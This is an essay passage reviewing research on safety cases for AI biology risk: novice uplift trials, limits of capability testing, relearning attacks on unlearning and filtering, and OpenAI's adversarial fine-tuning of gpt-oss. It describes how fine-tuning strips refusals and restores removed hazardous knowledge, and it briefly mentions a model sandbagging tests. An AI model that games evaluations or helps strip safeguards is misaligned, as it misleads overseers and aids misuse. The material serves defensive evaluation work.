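Answering an exam question takes a model one step, while building a weapon would take many. Longer tasks test whether the model can use its knowledge. They are also harder to pass by guessing, so a high score is stronger evidence of ability.

A low score is more ambiguous than a high one, because a long task fails if any part of it fails. A model might know all the relevant biology and still score zero because it cannot operate a piece of software. The score would show that the model cannot yet do the whole task alone, but not whether it could supply the dangerous part to a person who can handle the rest. If the next version is better with software, the score may jump without any change in the model's knowledge of biology.

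Refusals also make low scores ambiguous. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested four models on long virology problems and scored each refusal as zero. This is a sensible way to measure what a user would get, but it would be a mistake when arguing that a model cannot do a task, because the zero might come from refusal training that an attacker can remove.

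In the main part of their study, Zhang and colleagues gave novices eight sets of biology tasks, ranging from exam questions to long problems that took up to 13 hours. Ten participants without a scientific or technical background alternated between working with several models and working with the internet alone. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, mostly did one long task each under one of the two conditions. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert results. The experts had worked without models and had 15 to 30 minutes per question.

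The models often did better alone than the novices did with their help, so the novices were not using the models' full ability. Even if the assisted novices had done badly, that would not have shown that the models lacked the ability, because the novices might not have learned to use them well. A safety case that relies on a trial with people has to establish whether a poor result reflects a weak model or users who have not learned to use it.

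### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

All of this work was done on computers. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial in a laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience spent up to 39 four-hour sessions on tasks that together model the creation of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them equipment and goals, but no protocols or technical instruction. One group of 76 could use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The staff assessing the samples did not know which group each came from.

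The preregistered primary endpoint was completing all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four people in the model group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The difference was not statistically significant, and two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher rate.

Other results suggest that the model provided some benefit. In the model group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider and significant. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, the share of participants who completed the step was larger in the model group.

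Because so few people finished, the researchers later fitted a statistical model to the pooled evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that access to the AI models multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. The 95% credible interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Whether an effect at the upper end would matter depends on how much help a safety case counts as "meaningful", and Hong and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on this.

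The trial gives a developer only weak evidence that language models cannot help novices in the laboratory, even for the models it tested. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the internet group's much lower success rate, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed an effect that a safety case would have to treat as serious.

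The support is weaker still for later models, because the trial suggests that much of what held the participants back could change. The models frequently gave incorrect sequences and materials when participants asked for help with assembling DNA, and Hong and colleagues note that newer systems specialised in biology make far fewer such errors. The participants were also inexperienced with AI. They had four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of the model group never uploaded an image. Future novices will probably be better at using models. Hong and colleagues caution that their results may not be suitable for estimating the worst-case risk from frontier models.

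Trials are also slow. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out while the participants were still working, and the researchers published six months after the last session. By the time such a trial can inform a safety case, the developer is likely to be writing one for a newer model.

The contrast with Zhang and colleagues is still informative because the two studies used models of about the same generation. Models greatly improved novices' on-screen answers but made little measurable difference to whether they could finish the work by hand. Both groups in the laboratory rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, which suggests that much of the difficulty lay in manual skills that people learn by watching. An inability claim for these models would therefore depend more on the user's lack of manual skill than on the model's limits, and it would not cover a misuser who already had some laboratory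 training.

If novices with intact models do no better than novices with the internet, a trial of a model filtered to remove dangerous knowledge would probably find no difference either, whether or not the filtering had worked. To test the filter, the developer has to use tests that the intact model passes.

### Whether a test can put a ceiling on ability

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that capability evaluations can set a lower bound on a model's abilities, but that no amount of testing can set an upper bound and so prove the model unable to do a task. A success shows that the model can do at least that much, but after a failure testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out its best performance.

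Barnett and Thiergart's main example is a security benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo went from exploiting 5% of a common type of software weakness to exploiting 100%. The model itself had not changed, but it had better supporting software and several attempts. Google DeepMind's paper also cites this kind of twentyfold jump. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model can pick up a missing skill from material in its prompt, so failing every component of a task does not rule out succeeding at the whole task.

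Taken literally, the argument would rule out every inability claim, including one about a very weak model. Barnett and Thiergart make a weaker claim about misuse. Only the abilities that a human attacker can bring out matter there, so testers have to be better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities, but they do not have to find everything the model could do. Barnett and Thiergart think evaluations could meet this standard in principle, especially against amateurs, but that the evaluations that existed in 2024 were extremely unlikely to meet it.

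Testers' most useful advantage is that they can switch off refusals and fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. Feng and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that fine-tuning attacks tend to succeed at least as often as prompting attacks. If a model fails even after serious fine-tuning, a user who can only type prompts will probably fail too. Fine-tuning may teach the model something new, which makes a success hard to interpret but makes a failure better evidence of inability than a failure without fine-tuning. Testers still have to combine fine-tuning with good tools, because the improvement in the cybersecurity example came entirely from the software around the model.

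Fine-tuning can also counter sandbagging, as when a model detects a test of its hacking ability and does badly on purpose. This works when humans have examples of the task done properly, since training on them pushes the model to match them. Barnett and Thiergart object that nobody can supply examples of superhuman abilities, or of attacks no human has thought of. This matters less for misuse by novices, where the worry is mostly that a model will help them do things experts already know how to do.

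Testers have an advantage over attackers only while the weights are secure. Barnett and Thiergart point out that once somebody steals or publishes the weights, attackers are in essentially the same position as the testers. Attackers can start where the testers stopped and keep training, so the developer of an open-weight model can report only how much effort failed to bring out the ability.

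## Relearning attacks as a test of whether knowledge is gone

Testers use relearning attacks to tell whether a model's knowledge is suppressed or absent. A little training restores suppressed knowledge, but restoring absent knowledge takes as much training as teaching it to a model that never had it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define exactly what it means for knowledge to be absent from a model. They use facts that nobody could work out by guessing, such as that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 rather than 1949. An unlearning method has removed this fact if the resulting weights would have been the same, apart from random variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In information theory terms, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer is zero. Testers can't measure this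 directly in a real model, so they estimate it by attacking the model.

### Reading a recovery curve

A relearning attack produces a curve of accuracy on the removed material against training effort. Testers measure effort in tokens of training text or in steps, where a step is one update of the weights on a small batch of text. The curve starts at the unlearned model's score and usually rises. Many studies reduce it to one number, the effort needed to match the original model's accuracy.

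The relearning curve means little without a comparison. If a model regains its old accuracy after 200 steps, it may have had the knowledge all along, or 200 steps may be enough to teach it to any competent model. Deeb and Roger make this objection to earlier work that measured relearning time without a reliable baseline. Testers therefore need a control, a model of the same design trained on the same data minus the hazardous text. They attack both models in the same way, and the control's curve shows how much training it takes to teach the subject from scratch. The faster the unlearned model recovers compared with the control, the more knowledge it had retained.

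In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a control on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the control's outputs on text in both languages until the two were almost indistinguishable. Judged by its answers, the bilingual model had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, which started from random weights and imitated the same outputs, learned Korean at about the control's speed. An experiment with multiplication and division gave the same result. Two models can therefore give almost the same answers when only one has hidden knowledge, and comparing how fast they relearn can reveal it.

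A control takes too much compute for most studies of large models, so Deeb and Roger devised a substitute that takes less. They randomly split the unlearned facts into two groups, retrain the model on one and test it on the other. The facts are chosen so that knowing some of them doesn't help in guessing the rest. If accuracy rises on the facts left out of retraining, those facts must still have been in the model.

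### The first demonstrations

Deeb and Roger applied this test mainly to Llama 3, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters. They tried three unlearning methods on facts from its original training, including the years of historical events and a version of the WMDP hazard questions with overlapping items removed. In each attack, they retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on 157 others. The unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model had after the same retraining.

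The 88% recovery figure slightly overstates the attack's success, because guessing alone gets some multiple-choice questions right. If the original model scored 65% on questions with four options, recovering 88% of that score would restore about 80% of its margin over chance, which is still most of the knowledge.

The substitute for a control works only if the facts are independent. Deeb and Roger checked this with random birthdays for invented people. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays reached at most 31.2% on the held-out ones after retraining on the others, not far above chance. When the model had learned the birthdays in a separate round of fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods kept recovery below 35%. Knowledge added late seems easier to remove than knowledge from the original training, so the benchmarks of invented facts that researchers often use can make a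 method look more thorough than it is.

An attacker may not even need part of the forgotten material. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) made two open-weight models unlearn WMDP's biology and cybersecurity material, then trained them on harmless, loosely related text. To produce this text, they collected public articles related to 15 of the test questions and had a language model write general background paragraphs from them. They checked that the paragraphs did not directly answer any test question. After this training, the models again gave relevant answers to hazardous questions. In one example, an answer's relevance score fell from 8 to 1 after unlearning and returned to 8 after relearning. Another language model assigned these scores, which are weaker evidence than a check that the science was correct.

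Hu and colleagues got a cleaner result with the Harry Potter novels. They retrained an unlearned model on extracts that never mentioned Hermione Granger, and it began to produce her name again. The attack recovered such keywords more than 70% of the time when the unlearning had been light, and less often when it had been more extensive. In a test with fictional authors, the attack became less successful after about 40 steps of relearning. A tester who reports only the final point of a long attack could therefore miss an earlier recovery.

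*Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) attributes the effect of harmless text to sentence structure. Text whose sentences are built like the forgotten ones changes the model's parameters in nearly the same direction as the forgotten text would, even if the subject is different. This complicates the choice of harmless training text, because Feng and colleagues found that a model can also gain accuracy just by learning how the questions are written. A control model with no hidden knowledge helps distinguish the two effects, since it can learn the format but has no knowledge to recover.

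### How unlearning leaves knowledge behind

A later study, *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025), measured how much each neuron in an unlearned model pushes it towards or away from an answer it was trained to forget. If unlearning erased knowledge, the neurons that favour the answer should lose influence. With most of the methods tested, those neurons kept much of their influence while other neurons began to suppress the answer. Further training that disrupts the suppressing neurons brings the answer back.

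Yang and colleagues' attacks fit this account. They made the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 unlearn facts about celebrities until it got none of the tested ones right. Retraining it on a tenth of the forgotten facts raised its accuracy on the others to between 18% and 68%, depending on the unlearning method. Even retraining on 1,000 ordinary instructions unrelated to the celebrities raised accuracy to between 14% and 33%. Their own unlearning method, which penalises the growth of inhibiting neurons, held accuracy to about 15% or less in all three attacks on this model. On a second model, accuracy rose to 29% in one of the attacks.

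*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives a geometric explanation. As a model processes text, its internal activity varies a lot along a few directions and only slightly along the rest. Common unlearning methods mostly change the activity along those few high-variance directions, which many texts share, so training on almost any related text reverses the change. In a simplified mathematical model, the share of the change that relearning reverses along direction *k* after *T* steps is roughly 1 − exp(−*cσ*²*T*), where *σ*² is the variance along that direction and *c* is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance would take about a hundred times as many steps to recover. In the paper's measurements, relearning often reversed over 90% of the change along the high-variance directions.

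Relearning can also fail because unlearning damaged the model broadly, even if the knowledge was not removed. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) sort unlearning by whether further training can reverse it and whether it damages everything else the model knows. A single round of unlearning on a 6-billion-parameter model was mostly reversible and did limited damage. With one method, accuracy on the forgotten material fell from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%, and training once on that material brought it back to about 77%.

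When Xu and colleagues made up to 100 unlearning requests in a row, some models' performance collapsed on both forgotten and retained material. Retraining fully restored some of these models after prompting, jailbreaks and worked examples had all failed, but others never recovered. If a model still can't answer questions about pathogens because it can no longer do anything well, that is not evidence of targeted removal, so testers have to report its general ability alongside the recovery curve. Xu and colleagues found one case of apparently irreversible forgetting without this wider damage, and describe that outcome as exceptionally hard to achieve.

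### Methods that claim to resist relearning

Xiao and colleagues used their explanation to design an unlearning method that works along the small directions. They tested it on WMDP's cybersecurity questions with Deeb and Roger's attack, retraining on 80% of the questions and testing on the rest. The original model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, scored 57.6%. RMU, a widely used method that scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text, lowered the score to 28.7%, but relearning raised it back to 54.6%. Xiao and colleagues' best combination lowered the score to 25.9%, and relearning raised it only to 31.6%. The model lost little general knowledge.

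This is one of the strongest results for unlearning after training, since 31.6% is close to the highest accuracy that Deeb and Roger's model with no relevant knowledge reached, though on different questions. The explanation behind the method has less support than the result. The new technique made almost no difference when added to RMU alone, and relearning restored accuracy to 53.9%. It worked well only when combined with an earlier technique that removes the large directions from each training update. Deeb and Roger also warn that their attack could miss facts that a method had hidden separately in different parts of a model. They found that RepNoise, another method designed to withstand fine-tuning, failed once they searched widely enough for good training settings. A new method should be tested with that kind of search before a safety case relies on it.

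Other recent papers report the limits of their own methods. *BLADE* (2026) reports that its method scored best overall of eight methods on one test of forgetting fictional authors, but did worse after the researchers fine-tuned the model once on the forgotten text. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports slower relearning than with older methods, but faster than in a model retrained without the data. *Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that its method cut one model's compliance with hazardous open-ended requests by 91.4%, but the model's score on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell only from 49.3% to 48.0%. The model had mainly learned to refuse, so there was almost no lost accuracy to recover in the relearning test, which ran for just 100 steps.

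Lee and colleagues take a different approach, based on their experiment with Korean. They first unlearn the dangerous ability by an ordinary method, then train a fresh model to imitate the result. The new model learns the useful behaviour but not most of the hidden knowledge, and in some tests it relearned the ability almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less computing power adds random noise to the unlearned model's weights, then repairs the damage by imitation. Adding more noise makes the model more resistant to relearning but takes more computing power. In tests on small models made to unlearn Korean or arithmetic, the strongest setting matched the resistance of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, using 60–80% of the computing power.

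Methods that only adjust an existing model take little compute, but their effects can mostly be reversed. The method that comes closest to a control rebuilds most of the model.

### Models that never read the material

*Deep Ignorance* is the largest test of filtering as a defense against relearning. O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, all with the same architecture and 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens each. They trained one on all the data and the others on filtered text. Training began with a long phase on general web text and ended with 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text with more science.

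The strong filter used only the list of suspicious terms in both phases and removed 9.36% of the documents in the final phase. The weak filter was identical in the long phase, but in the final phase it also used a classifier to restore documents that the list had wrongly flagged, so it removed only 4.96%. Both filtered models scored near chance on the fill-in version of WMDP-Bio, and O'Brien and colleagues found no decline in abilities unrelated to biology.

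They compared these models with unfiltered ones protected by circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's internal activity when the forbidden subject comes up. Some versions also had a form of adversarial training. Before any attack, circuit breaking did slightly better than filtering on multiple-choice questions and slightly worse on the fill-in test.

The difference appeared under further training. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on WMDP's 24,453 papers about hazardous biology, which are closer to what a determined attacker would use than the harmless articles in Hu and colleagues' experiment. Some runs updated all the weights and others trained a small add-on. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of this training, over ten times as much as the protections added after training did. Fine-tuning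 on ordinary encyclopaedia text quickly undid circuit breaking but did not change the filtered models' hazard scores, as one would expect if they had nothing to recover.

Filtering held up less well when attackers manipulated the model's internal activity directly. These attacks were surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but not on the fill-in test. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the model had learned general tricks for picking an option.

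They also tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information supplied in the prompt. For each of 1,000 abstracts from the hazardous papers, a language model wrote a question designed to be hard for a non-expert to answer without the abstract but trivial with it. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking largely stopped this, because it disrupts the model's handling of the subject whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt.

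O'Brien and colleagues then combined the attacks, fine-tuning each model and giving it the abstracts. No defence they tested resisted the combined attack. Fine-tuning weakens the circuit breaking, and the abstracts supply the missing knowledge. Anyone who has downloaded a model can do both, so a developer who publishes weights cannot assume that an attacker must defeat the two defences separately. A host that does not let users fine-tune the model is better placed, because they cannot carry out that part of the attack.

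Filtering also seems to suit some dangers better than others. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, trained on data from which toxic and other harmful text had been filtered, and found that the filtering did not consistently make the models more resistant to fine-tuning. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts that come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply with harmful requests, which require no special knowledge.

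### Why the costs vary so much

Other studies also find that filtering usually resists relearning better than unlearning does, but by very different margins. Shilov and colleagues tried to remove biology from a model with 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia. After RMU, the model needed 13 million tokens of biology text to match the original. After filtering, it needed 85 or 92 million, depending on how much the filter had removed. It also needed 92 million after their own method, which confines biology to a small set of parameters and then deletes them. *Gradient Routing* (2024), which introduced the general approach, reports a similar effect in a model with 700 million parameters. After retraining on virology, the model's errors in predicting hazardous biology text were still clearly raised, while its errors on ordinary text had risen much less.

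Rathi and Radford measured how much training it takes to undo their medical filters. For their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, filtering out individual medical words and phrases made relearning take 13 times as much training as it did after RMU. Filtering out whole documents made it take only 1.5 times as much. How precisely a developer filters may therefore matter as much as the choice between filtering and unlearning.

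In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filter medical documents out of the training data and also use some of the removed documents as negative examples. Once every 50 training steps, they adjust the model to make it slightly worse at predicting medical text. The table shows how many million tokens of medical papers each model then had to be trained on to match an unfiltered model of the same size at predicting such papers.

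| Method | 113 million parameters | 224 million | 521 million | 1,030 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Filtering of words and phrases | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Document filtering with DETER | 0.39 | 0.47 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

DETER and the filtering of words and phrases use slightly different settings at the largest model size, but DETER's advantage clearly grows with scale. At that size, relearning after DETER takes about 20 times as much training as relearning after document filtering alone. The absolute amount is still tiny, since two million tokens is about 0.01% of the largest model's original training tokens.

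The table also shows document filtering failing after about 100,000 tokens, whereas O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models resisted 300 million. The two studies measure recovery differently. Glarou and Jaggi stop when a model predicts medical papers as well as the unfiltered one does, and part of that skill is probably familiarity with how medical papers are written, which a model can pick up quickly. O'Brien and colleagues test whether the model can answer questions about hazardous biology. The studies also used different models and filters. A developer therefore can't use a token count from one study as a safety margin for another model. The comparisons within each study are more reliable.

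DETER raises a problem for the relearning test. The test is meant to show whether knowledge is gone by comparing a model with a control that never saw the material, but DETER's models are harder to teach than the control because something in their weights obstructs learning. Difficulty relearning can therefore come from an obstacle as well as from ignorance, and somebody may later find an easy way around the obstacle. Deeb and Roger had already raised this concern about methods that aim to slow fine-tuning. If a model relearns much more slowly than the control, the developer has evidence of a barrier and should test it with different kinds of attack.

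### What it would cost an attacker

O'Brien and colleagues themselves doubt that 10,000 steps is much. Someone who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning almost certainly has the hardware, code and skill to run more, and a few thousand extra steps cost very little. Their longest attack used less than 0.06% as many tokens as the model's original training. Even knowledge that a model lacks can take little training to teach, because a capable model already has the general language and science on which the missing facts build. The gold standard in Google DeepMind's paper guarantees only that an attacker needs at least as much training as it would take to teach the ability afresh, and it sets no minimum for that amount.

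O'Brien and colleagues reply that data may cost more than computing power. An attacker needs good text to train on, and the WMDP paper reports spending of over $200,000 on its datasets and evaluations. O'Brien and colleagues infer that collecting suitable text could cost tens of thousands of dollars and require considerable expert input, and that truly hazardous material would be harder to assemble than WMDP's relatively harmless stand-in. They add that the relationship between the effort put into a dataset and how much a model learns from it is poorly understood.

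This argument is plausible for the novice in Clymer and colleagues' safety case, who has less than $30,000. It is weaker for open weights in general, where one skilled group can pay the cost for everyone. The $200,000 also covers writing exam questions, which an attacker doesn't need. A user could also place some of the documents an attacker would train on in the prompt. If these documents are easy to find, the filter fails the open-book test. Scarcity makes both attacks harder, so the protection from filtering depends heavily on how scarce the dangerous text is outside the model.

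Another reason for some caution is that the filter was well matched to the test. O'Brien and colleagues drew their list of suspicious terms from the same WMDP collection they later used for the fine-tuning attack, and the exam comes from the same project. Dangerous biology that uses different vocabulary might have slipped through, and the exam would not necessarily show it.

The models were also small, text-only and not instruction-tuned, and the experiment covered one domain using harmless proxy questions. Larger models may be easier to reteach. Rathi and Radford found that as models grow, the fine-tuning needed to undo filtering or RMU shrinks as a share of the original training, and it shrinks faster for RMU. In Glarou and Jaggi's experiments, document filtering was no harder to undo in a model nine times the size of the smallest. DETER did become harder to undo as models grew, but only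 up to about 1 billion parameters. None of these studies shows how well filtering would resist relearning in a frontier model.

### A threat for open weights, a diagnosis for hosted models

A relearning attack on an open-weight model tests something that an attacker may really do. The test is useful when it measures how much an attacker would need to restore the dangerous capability, so the tester should use whatever an attacker could get, including hazardous papers, the best training settings and documents in the prompt. The resulting model is equally dangerous whether the attack uncovers old knowledge or teaches new knowledge. A barrier like DETER's therefore deserves full credit in a safety case for as long as it withstands such attacks.

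Users of a hosted model normally cannot run a relearning attack, but the host can, to find out whether the model holds knowledge that a future jailbreak might release. O'Brien and colleagues cite several earlier works arguing that resistance to many kinds of tampering is strong evidence that a model lacks the underlying mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. This evidence would be valuable because, as Deeb and Roger point out, nobody can try every jailbreak, and direct tests tend to overestimate how well a model resists them.

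Testing whether knowledge is gone requires a different experiment from rehearsing an attack, because it matters whether the training taught the model something new. The tester should therefore train the model on harmless text, or on facts separate from those in the exam, and compare the result with a control. Training on the hazardous papers would make the result hard to interpret, because a model without the knowledge would learn from them too.

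If a relearning attack recovers the knowledge, a developer cannot claim that an open-weight model is unable to provide it, but unlearning may still serve as one layer of access control around a hosted model. Xu and colleagues' collapsed models recovered under retraining but not under prompting, which shows that a model can retain knowledge its users cannot reach. Deeb and Roger accept that safety does not strictly require removing information, since making it hard enough to reach may be sufficient. A developer who uses unlearning this way has to test it with prompts.

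A good result on a relearning test makes it less likely that a clever prompt will draw the removed facts out of the weights, but a user can still supply the facts, as the open-book test showed. Hu and colleagues also list fine-tuning services as a way to mount their attack, which worked even with harmless-looking training text. A host that offers fine-tuning therefore has to treat relearning as a threat, in addition to using it as a test.

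Outside reviewers can repeat the relearning test on a hosted model only if the developer lets them fine-tune it. To check the result properly, they would also need a control model, which the developer may never have trained.

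## Released models whose safety rested on missing ability

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune the model to test the developer's claims about what it cannot do. OpenAI ran this test on gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025, while outside researchers ran it on the genome model Evo 2 after its release.

### OpenAI attacks its own model

OpenAI's gpt-oss models are two text-only language models. The larger has 117 billion parameters and runs on a single high-end graphics processor. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI removed hazardous material, especially about biosecurity, from the training text, using filters built for its earlier model GPT-4o. It then trained the models to refuse harmful requests.

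OpenAI acknowledged that attackers could remove the model's refusals by fine-tuning, and that after release it could neither add safeguards nor revoke access. Instead of resting its case on refusals, it asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the larger model until it reached "High" capability under the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks. In biology, High means that the model gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, that enables them to create known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could already do in biology. Only a "no" to the first question is an inability claim, because the second question compares the model with other developers' models.

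To answer the first question, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) took the role of an attacker in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had machine learning expertise, good training infrastructure, specialist data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but lacked the means to train such a model from scratch. This attacker is far more capable than a novice, as a test of open weights requires.

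Wallace and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero and left its general ability intact. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and answer specialist questions, including many about errors in laboratory procedures. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 capture-the-flag exercises.

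They compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a hosted model that the company had already rated below High, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The table shows how the fine-tuned model did on OpenAI's four biology tests.

| Test | Against o3 | Against the open-weight models | Against human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | Worse | No clear difference | Better |
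| Multiple-choice questions on practical know-how | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 | Better than most individual experts, worse than their consensus |
| Finding errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Worse |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Worse |

The first row shows that the model had some knowledge of the subject. The released version scored zero there only because it refused to answer. OpenAI's claim of inability rests mainly on the last two rows, where the model still fell short of experts at troubleshooting after training aimed at that weakness. The claim covers only troubleshooting skill, so it doesn't imply that the model lacked hazardous knowledge.

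SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with web access. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the evidence and concluded that the model did not reach High.

Much of the support for that conclusion comes from a comparison with o3. If the fine-tuned model is no more capable than o3, and o3 is below High, then the fine-tuned model is below High too. But this adds little margin beyond o3's, because the two models performed equally well on SecureBio's tests. The threshold was also close, since OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, a month before it released gpt-oss.

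In cybersecurity, the fine-tuning barely helped. The fine-tuned model scored 3 percentage points below o3 on professional-level exercises, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early. Better software around the model might correct these weaknesses, so the cybersecurity claim is fragile. Wallace and colleagues tried some simple software of this kind, with little effect, but acknowledge that more elaborate versions had raised performance in other studies.

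### How much the filtering contributed

Wallace and colleagues also tested whether the changes to gpt-oss's training data had an effect. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous text and roughly halved the amount of text it used from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose training data had not been cut in this way. After they trained both models to stop refusing, the two did about equally well in biology.

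This is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison, since the two models differ in other ways. It also tests the effect of halving the biology text more directly than the effect of removing hazardous documents. Still, it gives no sign that the data changes made gpt-oss noticeably worse at biology. Wallace and colleagues suggest that an attacker may therefore gain little from quickly training the model on more biology text.

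The researchers attacked gpt-oss with reinforcement learning. They did not try adding back the filtered documents, though they say doing so might have raised the scores further. The study therefore gives evidence of what gpt-oss could do under one strong attack, but little evidence of how durable its filter is.

### What the outside reviewers asked for

Before the release, OpenAI sought outside reviews of the method from SecureBio, the evaluation organisation METR and the researcher Daniel Kang. The reviewers received an early draft of the paper and unpublished details of the data and tests, and had an hour to question the researchers. OpenAI acted on 11 of their 22 recommendations, including 9 of the 12 they had labelled highly urgent.

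Several of these changes made the attack or the tests stronger. OpenAI added training data on debugging laboratory procedures and updated an old virology test. It also created the test on unpublished procedures, whose answers a model could not have found online. Other changes made the results easier to interpret, such as separating failures caused by refusals from other failures and stating what kind of experts the human scores came from.

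OpenAI declined three urgent requests. One was to let the model make several attempts in every evaluation and pick the best. OpenAI had done this in some tests and expected little benefit from doing it in the others. Another was to estimate how much an open model could help where a hosted model refuses. OpenAI replied that its hosted models rarely refused the harmless questions used as stand-ins, so the comparison would reveal little about real malicious tasks.

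Third, the reviewers asked OpenAI to stop using the test on published laboratory procedures to decide whether a model is High, because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI kept the test as a required part of the assessment, arguing that dropping it would leave a major gap. If a model must pass a test to be rated High, a flaw in that test can keep a dangerous model below the threshold, and gpt-oss did worse than experts on this one. The new test on unpublished procedures partly addresses the objection, since gpt-oss fell short there as well.

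The model card lists the urgent requests that OpenAI declined, but not the eight others that it did not act on. The review also covered the method, but OpenAI made the decision to release. Outsiders can now fine-tune the published weights, but they cannot repeat the same attack without OpenAI's private data and training system.

### Adding little to what already exists

OpenAI's second claim was that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the biological abilities of open-weight models. At first the company compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the fine-tuned gpt-oss generally did better. After other developers released Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, OpenAI added them to the comparison and found them competitive with its fine-tuned model.

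The new releases strengthened OpenAI's argument even though gpt-oss had not changed. An inability claim depends on the model and on what attackers can do with it, whereas a claim of small marginal risk also depends on what others have published. The latter could be true of a very dangerous model if an equally dangerous one were already available, so it does not show that the model cannot help a novice build a weapon.

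OpenAI's comparison was cautious in one respect, because the company fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals. It therefore probably underestimated what attackers could do with the rival models and overestimated how much gpt-oss would add to the risk. But Wallace and colleagues note that, apart from its scores, a model might also add to the risk by being easier to fine-tune or run, or by making fewer things up.

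The argument's larger weakness is that small increases add up when several developers rely on it. If five releases each score 3 points higher than the last on a test of dangerous ability, each developer could reasonably call its own contribution small, but together they would raise the highest publicly available score by 15 points. Wallace and colleagues warn of such a sequence and advise developers to consider absolute as well as marginal risk. The highest public score cannot fall again, because the earlier models remain in circulation.

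### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

Evo 2 processes DNA sequences instead of human language. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, developed it with NVIDIA and several universities, and published the weights. The model learned to predict the next base pair in a sequence by training on about nine trillion of them, which also lets it estimate the effects of mutations and propose new sequences.

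Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, which include plants, animals and people. *The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the omission made the model worse at modeling human viruses' sequences and at making predictions about them. Maiwald and colleagues describe filtering as the preferred safeguard for biological models of this type. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, likewise removed many viral proteins from its training data.

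Two groups tested whether fine-tuning could restore abilities that Evo 2 lacked. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*, fine-tuned it on viral genomes excluded from its training data and improved some abilities that could be misused. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, measured recovery in more detail on the 7-billion-parameter version and found that it varied by ability.

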